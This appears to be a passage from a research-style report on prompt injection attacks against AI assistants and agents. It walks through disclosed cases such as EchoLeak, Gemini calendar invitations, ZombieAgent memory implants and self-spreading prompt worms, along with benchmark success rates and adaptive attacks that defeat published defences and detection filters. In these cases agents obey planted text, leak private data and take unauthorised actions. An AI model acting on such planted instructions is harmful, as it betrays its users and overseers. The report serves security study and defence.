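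Others hope that training can make obedience to planted text rare enough to tolerate. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the model to refuse. This finding does not cover attacks that OpenAI has not discovered, and even a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of one in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand messages has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse the same message every time, while attackers can learn from refusals and change their approach.

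Whether a given rate is low enough depends on the agent's privileges. An occasional false summary may be acceptable where an occasional unauthorised payment is not. Adding a filter lowers the rate further but creates a weakness that Bratus and colleagues described in 2014, which is that two programs can break a security check by interpreting the same message differently. On Android, the component that verified an app's signature read the package differently from the component that installed it, so phones could install unsigned content. A filter and a model can also interpret the same text differently, because the model may be able to decode a language or an encoding that the filter cannot.

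The security company Semgrep argues in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that neither the problem nor its solution is new. It describes agents as confused deputies and says that "we first proposed the solution forty-nine years ago", namely capabilities. The diagnosis is largely right, since Cohen's general interpretation and Hardy's two sources of authority, both described in the 1980s, fit an email agent well.

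Capabilities would help in many cases too. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the software can give the agent a capability to read mail but not to send it, so no email can make the agent send out a file. But if the user asks the agent to read invoices and pay those that are due, the agent needs a capability to make payments and has to decide how to use it based on text that strangers wrote. Hardy's compiler never had to do this, because its user named the output file directly. The software can restrict payments to approved suppliers and set a maximum amount, but the agent may still pay a false invoice that falls within those limits.

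## Disclosed attacks on deployed AI assistants, 2023 to 2026

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French, but the model instead followed an order contained in the sentence. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name because programmers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, a mistake that resembled SQL injection. Willison hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection".

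The early cases were mostly embarrassing. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Twitter users put instructions in their posts, and the bot soon published nonsense and, once, a threat to overthrow the president.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which the user is innocent and the hostile text is in something the model looks up, rather than written to the model directly. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection. The researchers tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a part of the page that a visitor would not see. In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then began asking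 personal questions, obtained a name and used flattery to press the "journalist" to follow a link. The planted text had specified the goal but not the flattery. In other tests, the researchers made Bing Chat give deliberately wrong summaries.

Bing Chat could do little except search and talk, so an attacker could only make it give false answers or persuade the user to reveal information. The researchers used local copies of pages and exposed no real users. To demonstrate more serious attacks, they built mock assistants with email, an address book and saved notes. They showed that planted text could make an assistant forward it to the user's contacts, and that it could survive a reset because the assistant had saved it as a note. All of these systems are long obsolete, but later researchers have found much the same weaknesses in products in real use.

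### Company data in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025 the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this with a single email, an attack it named EchoLeak.

The email was plain text that looked like ordinary business correspondence. It had no effect until the employee later asked Copilot a question. The software could then retrieve the email together with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read any mail and files that the employee could, but could not send email. Instead, the model included a picture in its answer, and the program displaying the answer leaked the stolen data by fetching the picture from a web address that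 contained it. Palme had warned in 1999 about the same kind of leak through outside images in formatted mail, but in this attack the attacker's text could also have the model select what to send.

EchoLeak leaked data without running any foreign code. Aim's own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), in effect describes Copilot as a confused deputy.

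Microsoft took about five months to fix the problem. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, considered this very slow for such a flaw. He said the delay was partly due to Microsoft having to work out which of its teams should deal with it. A first repair in April was incomplete, and Microsoft found related problems in May. It made the final changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

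Nobody has reported any victims. Microsoft said it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the vulnerability three days after publication and listed exploitation as "none" (GCVE, 2025).

Aim described EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral write that no real-world breaches had been confirmed before EchoLeak, but by their own account EchoLeak wasn't a breach either. Researchers had shown that the attack worked against a widely used product.

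Eighteen months later, the same research group, by then part of Cato Networks, described three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026. As before, the attacker sends an email, which can sit unread until the employee makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves it. The attack then discloses data from the work emails, chats and files that Copilot can access. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but it did not stop the attacks. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no attacks on real users.

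*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made." This is a security company's opinion, but the second set of flaws partly supports it. Microsoft had closed the routes through which EchoLeak sent data out, but an outsider's email could still share a context with confidential documents and influence what the model did with them. If the first fix had removed that influence, the three new routes would have been useless to an attacker.

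### A calendar invitation that opened a window

In these attacks, Copilot could only read data. Google's Gemini assistants could also delete calendar events, open apps on a phone and operate devices in the home. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on these assistants, using text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents.

In the calendar attacks, the planted text could be the title of an invitation. It had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into the context along with the user's genuine appointments. Some of the 14 attacks made Gemini open the windows of an apartment, turn on the boiler, delete events, or start a video call that showed the user to a stranger. Others located the user, extracted emails, or produced abusive and false statements. An invitation also stays in the calendar,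 and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that it can take effect whenever a question retrieves it, although retrieval is not guaranteed.

The tests harmed no outsiders because the researchers attacked only their own accounts and, apparently, their own windows. They rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risk, using a scale adapted from car security that combines the damage an attack could do with how practical it is. Those ratings are the researchers' judgements and give little indication of how often anyone would attempt such attacks.

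The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, then introduced stricter handling of links, classifiers to detect planted instructions, and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that these measures could lower the risk to between very low and medium. Google thanked the researchers in a statement but described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

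The requests for confirmation resemble Word's macro warnings, which people clicked through, but they may work somewhat better. A Word user had to decide whether to trust a program without knowing what it would do, whereas most people can tell whether they want a window opened. Requests to open a link or share a file are harder to judge because they may be a normal part of the task.

### Instructions that stayed in memory

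Deleting the hostile email or invitation would have ended the attacks on Copilot and Gemini described so far, at least for later conversations. *ZombieAgent* (2026), an alert that the security company Radware published on 8 January, describes an attack that could continue even after the user deleted the message. The attack affected an OpenAI agent that could read a user's email and keep notes about the user between sessions.

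The attack began with an email or document containing hidden instructions, which the agent read when the user asked it to summarize the inbox or search for messages. According to Radware, the instructions could make the agent collect data and send it out, and also store an unauthorized rule in its long-term memory. The agent would then follow the rule whenever the user asked for anything, often before answering the request, and so disclose data repeatedly.

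Greshake and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a mock assistant could reinfect itself from its own notes, and Radware reported the attack in a commercial service. The attack is also a practical example of a stored rule losing any label that marked it as untrusted. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that removing the original email does not then remove the implant, but clearing or rebuilding the memory does, with no change to the model. This fix is fairly simple, but someone has to know that it is needed.

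Victims of ZombieAgent might not know they have been attacked. The compromised agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so Radware argues that its actions leave no trace on the user's computer or the company network, where security staff would normally look. ZombieAgent also got around restrictions that OpenAI had introduced after ShadowLeak, an earlier attack that Radware had found. With EchoLeak and ReLeak, too, researchers found a way to get data out that the vendor's existing restrictions did not block.

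The alert names no victims and does not describe OpenAI's response. It is also partly a sales document, and ends by inviting readers to try Radware's protection for agents. It is therefore weaker evidence than the reports on Copilot and Gemini, whose makers publicly confirmed that they had acted on the findings.

### A bug report and a programmer's private files

AI coding assistants read a lot of text written by strangers, including third-party code, its documentation and bug reports. Greshake and colleagues tested whether such text could manipulate GitHub Copilot, which in 2023 mainly suggested the next lines of a program. They put instructions in a comment inside a software package. When a programmer opened the package in an editor, the comment could enter the model's context and influence its suggestions. But the effect was fragile, and much weaker when the comment was part of a larger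 program. For the attack to succeed, the programmer also had to accept a bad suggestion.

In May 2025, the Swiss company Invariant Labs published an attack on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude and was connected to a programmer's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss faults. The account held a public project, on which anyone could file a fault report, and private projects that only the owner could see. An attacker filed a report containing instructions for the agent. When the programmer asked the agent to look at the open reports, it read the attacker's report, looked through the private projects, and copied information from them into a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could read it.

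The agent had the owner's access to every project, although the request concerned only one. It took an unauthorised action that disclosed data. Invariant had set up the example itself and reported no victims. The software that connects agents to GitHub had worked as designed, so Invariant argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching that software alone. One of its suggestions was to limit an agent to a single project per session, which is close to Hardy's capabilities. The agent could also ask before each action, but Invariant observed that many users tell their agents to stop asking.

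Other attacks on programming agents have given the attacker control of the computer. Gruss told Goldman that Aim's researchers had run malicious code on developers' machines through such agents. This differs from the flaws in Git settings that Manifold Security found in 2026, where a command could run before the model had read anything. The difference matters for the repair because developers can stop an agent from running Git on an untrusted folder, but they can't stop it from reading fault reports if that is its job.

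### What "zero-click" means

Aim called EchoLeak a zero-click attack, and Cato and Radware said the same of ReLeak and ZombieAgent, respectively, but all three required the user to ask the assistant for something. Ravia writes that EchoLeak did not rely on "any specific victim behavior", which is true if it means that the victim had to do something, but nothing specific. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work, so an employee who never did would have been safe from the attack they describe. Goldman's article, by contrast, gives the impression that Copilot scans mail in the background and acts on it.

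Researchers do not apply the label "zero-click" consistently. Nassi and colleagues score attacks by how much the user has to do. They reserve "no interaction" for true zero-click attacks and use "standard interaction" for attacks that begin with a common request, such as asking to see recent emails. By that standard, ZombieAgent would not be zero-click.

Official scorers have also disagreed about whether an attack requires user interaction. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that began when the victim clicked a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, citing the need for user interaction. The US National Vulnerability Database listed it as needing no user interaction and gave it 7.5.

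These attacks are more usefully compared by the actions that triggered them, and by whether the people involved had any reason to connect those actions with the hostile item.

| Attack | What the victim did | Did the victim choose to open the hostile item? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, 1995 | Opened a Word document | Yes |
| BubbleBoy, 1999 | Opened a message, or let Outlook Express preview it | Not always |
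| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | Nothing | No |
| EchoLeak and ReLeak, 2025–2026 | Asked Copilot a question | No |
| Gemini invitation, 2025 | Asked about upcoming events | No |
| GitHub fault report, 2025 | Asked an agent to look at open reports | No, but asked for the group it was in |
| ZombieAgent, 2026 | Asked for an inbox summary, then made any later request | No |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Clicked a link | Yes |

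FORCEDENTRY is the only attack in the table that needed nothing from the victim, because the phone processed the file as soon as it arrived. The assistant attacks more closely resemble those on the Outlook Express preview pane. In both, a person performs an ordinary action and the software processes a stranger's message as part of it. Someone using the preview pane could see which message was on the screen, but a Copilot user asking about a project cannot tell which emails the software will retrieve. EchoLeak also made Copilot conceal the role of the attacker's email in the answer.

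The label is therefore misleading about the mechanism but fairly accurate about what users can do to protect themselves. For decades the standard advice has been to avoid opening unexpected attachments and clicking on strange links, but a person can follow it perfectly and still fall victim to EchoLeak. The advice remains useful against other attacks on these assistants, such as RovoBlast, in which one crafted link could make Atlassian's AI assistant leak company data. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Atlassian has fixed the flaw. The advice would also help against CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that combined a malicious link with instructions planted in memory (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*).

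The need for a request gives some protection, because whether the assistant retrieves the attacker's text depends on what the user asks. This protection disappears if a company sets up an agent to process every message on arrival. These attacks would then be much closer to FORCEDENTRY, without any change to the model.

### Text that spreads itself

The Melissa virus needed a macro to mail itself to 50 people. An assistant that can read and write email might spread a paragraph of English without a macro, if the paragraph got the assistant to copy it into outgoing messages.

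In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used their mock email client to demonstrate a message that spreads itself through AI assistants. A year later, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a more complete version, Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They tested it on an email assistant that saved incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. The hostile message contained instructions to copy its own text and add private information from the user's mail. When the assistant retrieved that message for a later reply, it included both in the reply, which the recipient's assistant then saved.

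Matsuoka summarises an updated version of the study, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. The researchers also passed the text along a chain of 20 assistants. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text still copied itself and disclosed data nearly every time at the end of the chain. The rate fell to 64 percent with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is an old model.

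A one-in-five chance of infection can be enough for an epidemic, because spread depends on how many new infections each infected assistant causes. If an assistant sends n messages before somebody cleans it up, and each message has probability p of infecting another assistant, the expected number is n × p. At p = 0.2, the infection grows once n exceeds five, provided every recipient uses a similarly vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in ten does, p falls to 0.02 and n must exceed 50. Purdue made essentially the same argument in 1995 about the variety of mail programs.

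Matsuoka describes Morris II more carefully than *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), which says it spread "without user interaction". The recipient did not have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the software had to save and retrieve the message automatically, and in some of the tests a person had to send the draft. The private information went to other people in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker. The researchers had built the email assistants themselves.

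Later work tested software that people use. AgentWorm, another study Matsuoka describes, tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. OpenClaw is an agent framework whose agents can run commands and message each other. One message could lead an agent to write the attacker's text into its startup settings, act on it after a restart and pass it to other agents. The whole sequence worked in 63 percent of 2,250 trials across five models. Once in the settings, the text survived five restarts in all 90 tests. Spread by language alone was less reliable because the text degraded as agents passed it on, and it averaged three steps before failing. The full sequence never succeeded when the researchers ran the agents in temporary sandboxes that could not change the host's settings. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations they could examine had that sandbox turned on, although this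 does not prove that every agent using them was open to attack.

This outcome was more serious than Morris II's because OpenClaw agents could run the attacker's commands. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the research to worms that spread between different agent platforms, again in controlled environments.

Some writers also use "AI worm" for a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each computer it reaches. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that, according to Matsuoka, copied itself to an average of 20 machines in a contained network of 33. It is a conventional worm with a much better way of choosing its attacks, because it can infect a computer that has no AI assistant and reads no text.

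None of these studies reports an outbreak of self-spreading prompts among real users. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, says that Morris II shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has been observed on public email systems. Radware states that a compromised agent could harvest addresses and forward the attack, but describes no case of this. Parts of such an attack do exist outside laboratories. Matsuoka cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious add-ons for agents among 98,380 in two public collections, though none spread by itself. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that criminals have also begun putting hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails.

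### What a case report can prove

A case report such as EchoLeak proves that an attack was possible against a particular product on a given date, but a demonstration on a mock assistant leaves open whether a real product's filters and permissions would have stopped the attack. Microsoft had installed several protections in Copilot, and the EchoLeak attack got past all of them.

Matsuoka grades evidence on a four-level scale. Level A covers attacks that researchers construct and measure under controlled conditions. Level B covers real, unmodified systems that behave insecurely, with no evidence of malicious use. Level C requires a confirmed malicious artefact or a real compromise, and Level D is conjecture. The attacks on Copilot and Gemini fit Level B best. None of the five cases in this section reaches Level C, although some coverage implies otherwise. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in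 Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The hackers in the title were Cato's researchers, who published after Microsoft had fixed the flaws.

Case reports cannot show how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attempt that worked and seldom the number that failed. Aim spent about three months analyzing Copilot before it had a working attack, according to Goldman, whereas Nassi and colleagues stress that simple text in an invitation was enough against Gemini. Two products and two teams are too few to show which is typical. The number of reports is no better as a measure. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four attacks on AI agents in about ten days of July 2026 and traced them to one shared flaw. But in the first of them, a malicious browser extension operated Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by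 forging a user's click, without planting any text for the model to misread.

The absence of known victims does not show that there were none. If Radware is right that these attacks leave no trace on the customer's side, customers could rarely report them. Microsoft and OpenAI can see much more because they run the services. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak therefore carries more weight than Aim's, though Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked.

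Security firms and assistant makers both have an interest in how people interpret these cases. Aim's report on EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, and Cato and Radware also sell protection for AI systems. A memorable name and a claim to be first bring publicity. Assistant makers have an incentive to play flaws down. These opposing incentives may help explain why Google chose the word "theoretical", and why Varonis called SearchLeak critical when Microsoft rated it medium. A finding can be true despite a commercial motive, and the best check is whether the vendor changed its product in response, as Microsoft and Google both did. Their repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they don't support the larger claims that came with them, such as Gruss's remark that anyone deploying agents should be "terrified". Whether that is justified depends on how often such attacks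 work, which nobody can learn from a handful of successes.

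## How often agents obey planted text in experiments

Researchers measure how often attacks work by repeatedly attacking agents they control and calculating the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for recent agents range from zero to more than 90 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, had a success rate of 0 percent in one test and 91 percent in another.

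### How researchers build a test

In a typical experiment, researchers give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarizing unread email and forwarding the summary to a team leader. They plant text in something the agent will read during the task, then check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. Most researchers also score whether the agent finished the original task, because an agent that refused to read any email would be safe from text planted there but couldn't do the task.

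Many later tests follow the model of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark introduced with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; and a team's Slack messages. The benchmark now has more than 900 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The planted text appears where an agent would normally find text from strangers, such as the body of an email. When the agent stops, an ordinary program checks whether an email was sent or money moved in the simulation, so nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote.

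AgentDojo's developers also give each attacker's goal to the agent as if it were a normal request from the user. If the agent can't complete the goal even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

Debenedetti and colleagues listed several limits of the original version. Its attacks were fairly simple, it tested only agents that process text, and it didn't restrict the length or format of the planted text, although a real attacker might have to fit a message into a calendar title. Every instruction in the outside material was also hostile, so an agent could score well by ignoring all of them. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that treats all outside text as data will fail some of its legitimate tasks. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer and require the agent to change its plans along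 the way.

Other recent benchmarks show that the success rate depends heavily on what the researchers choose to count. *LivePI* (2026) compares places an attacker might plant text. Text planted in email succeeded in 2 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model. Text in a Gist, a snippet shared on GitHub, never worked against four of the models but worked in 20 percent of cases against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages in a group chat succeeded against every model, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in how the agent software handled chat messages. An average over all these places would therefore depend heavily on how many chat messages the researchers included.

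The measured success rate also depends on how runs are scored. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge classed 19.6 percent of attacked runs as compromised, while fixed checks classed 15.4 percent that way. Planted text also made agents worse at their legitimate tasks. Newer models were not consistently safer. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.6 percent against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 percent against the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano may have scored well partly because it was less able to carry out the attacker's goal.

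### Inviting the public to attack

Testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks. A contest better reflects how real attackers behave, because participants can see what fails and try something else.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by Microsoft and several partners, in which participants sent messages to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it use a tool without the user's authority. The organisers varied the model, the defences and the way the assistant retrieved mail, and collected 208,095 different submissions from 839 people. Other researchers can now test defences on attacks that participants refined against working protections.

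*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a larger set of attempts, from a competition that covered agents using tools, writing code and operating a computer through its screen. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and also met a concealment requirement, which is a stricter test than AgentDojo's. However, participants had the advantage of seeing the agent's whole conversation, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees nothing unless it replies.

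Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that worked on one model worked on others. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models in 44 to 81 percent of cases, while attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on stronger ones. A company's training methods predicted its models' robustness better than the models' capability did.

In the 2025 study *Control at Stake*, Wu, Nan and colleagues assembled 1,404 email agents from existing frameworks, applications, language models and mail services. They hijacked all of them, in an average of about two attempts each. This 100 percent and the competition's 3 percent measure different things, because Wu and colleagues counted an agent as hijacked once any attempt had worked. But two attempts per agent still implies a far higher success rate per attempt than the competition found. The two studies used different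 models, attacks and goals, so the gap does not show that agents became safer between them.

### Defences before and after an adaptive attack

Developers of a defence usually test it on attacks that already exist. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen for each one. In these adaptive attacks, the attacker adjusts to the defence and can spend a lot of computing power on it. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 percent against most of the 12.

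In each automated attack, a program proposed a text, scored how close it came to the goal, and used the score to choose the next one. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system. Two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest address prompt injection.

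Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 percent for AgentDojo's standard attacks, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defences. The contestants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The kinds of attack that worked did not differ measurably from those that worked on the same models without a defence.

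Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text returned by a tool has no authority. StruQ, which uses separate channels for instructions and data, and MetaSecAlign, which is meant for agents, were both trained on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but an adaptive search for attacks raised it to 96 percent. Attacks on StruQ worked in every case tested, though the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Many of the successful texts impersonated the developer's instructions, even though both models had been trained to distinguish those instructions from other text.

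A detection filter is a second, usually smaller model that looks for planted instructions and blocks them. Three filters, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. These attackers had an unusual advantage because they could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, but contestants with less information also got past the filters hundreds of times. Many of the successful texts read like routine office policy, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

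Some defences depend on keeping something secret from the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the planted text. The adaptive search beat MELON 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 percent when the attacker knew the full design.

These percentages do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence on the test its own developers had used. They also did not try to measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. A company might reasonably want a defence that each attacker needs several days of computing to break, although Nasr and colleagues would not call it secure. Their automated methods were not the best available attackers, since on a selected set of cases automated search succeeded in 69 percent,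 while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

Given this result, it is hard to see how any published rate based only on known attacks can be evidence of security. A failed attempt to break a defence shows only that those attackers failed, and the 1 and 2 percent figures came from attackers who had not adapted to the defence at all. But the study does not rule out training as a defence. In earlier work on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, while generating new attacks throughout training produced real but limited robustness. AI companies have since begun training agents in a similar way.

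### Results for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests could no longer distinguish between good models. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play and used it to find weaknesses in its models and make them more robust.

OpenAI reports indirect injection separately from direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 percent of attacks in the company's indirect tests. In October, OpenAI reported that the model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99 percent of direct and 97.13 percent of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores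 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The newer model's indirect failure rate of 2.87 percent is an improvement only if OpenAI used the same attacks on both models. Both models failed much more often on indirect attacks, the kind that matters for an agent reading email.

A model trained against one automated attacker may also learn that attacker's habits, which tests by other organisations help to check. Gray Swan, a security company, turned attacks from its public competitions into a benchmark with help from British and American government institutes. On the version in use in July, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures from Anthropic quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). This does not conflict with OpenAI's 3.77 percent, which averages single attempts in other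 environments.

The most detailed published results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. In Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, an attacker succeeded against the model 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. Almost all successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent. Gray Swan ran Claude without the safeguards Anthropic designed specifically for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, but Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

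Even on this one benchmark, rates change over time. The Decoder reported 2.0 percent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in July. By September the rate was 4.8 percent, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that contestants had recently attacked, because a benchmark built from those attacks is harder on the models they targeted.

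All of those attacks were recycled, but for coding agents Anthropic also reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The "probes" are an Anthropic safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

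| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The first two columns cover the same models and scenarios, so the whole increase comes from the stronger attacker. Opus 5 had looked safer than either Fable model, but against this attacker it was the most vulnerable of the four. The probes helped a great deal, but even with them in place, the stronger attacker found at least one successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

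Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of real risk, because an outside attacker could not normally practise on the exact task or make 200 attempts without attracting attention. That is a fair reason not to take the 56.87 percent figure literally, but it applies less to public software that attackers can install and study themselves.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include many answers from a different model. When Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, the software passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack was against it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and the attacks in them may have been easier to resist. The combined figure is the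 relevant one for customers, since they get whichever model answers.

Attack success rates were much lower in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, an automated attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07 percent. In web browsers, attackers succeeded in 2.64 percent of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's full set. But the browser attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the full safeguards. These figures also describe the previous version of the model, which Anthropic upgraded to Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

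Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company tests for prompt injection with automated attacks aimed at stealing data, first on an undefended model and then on defended ones. For Gemini 4, the newest generation, the evidence comes mostly from PromptArmor, a company that sells security products. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, Gemini 4 resists the attacks in other benchmarks well, but an attacker who prepares new ones can still succeed.

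### One percent, repeated

A success rate of 1 percent sounds low. If attempts are independent, though, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent.

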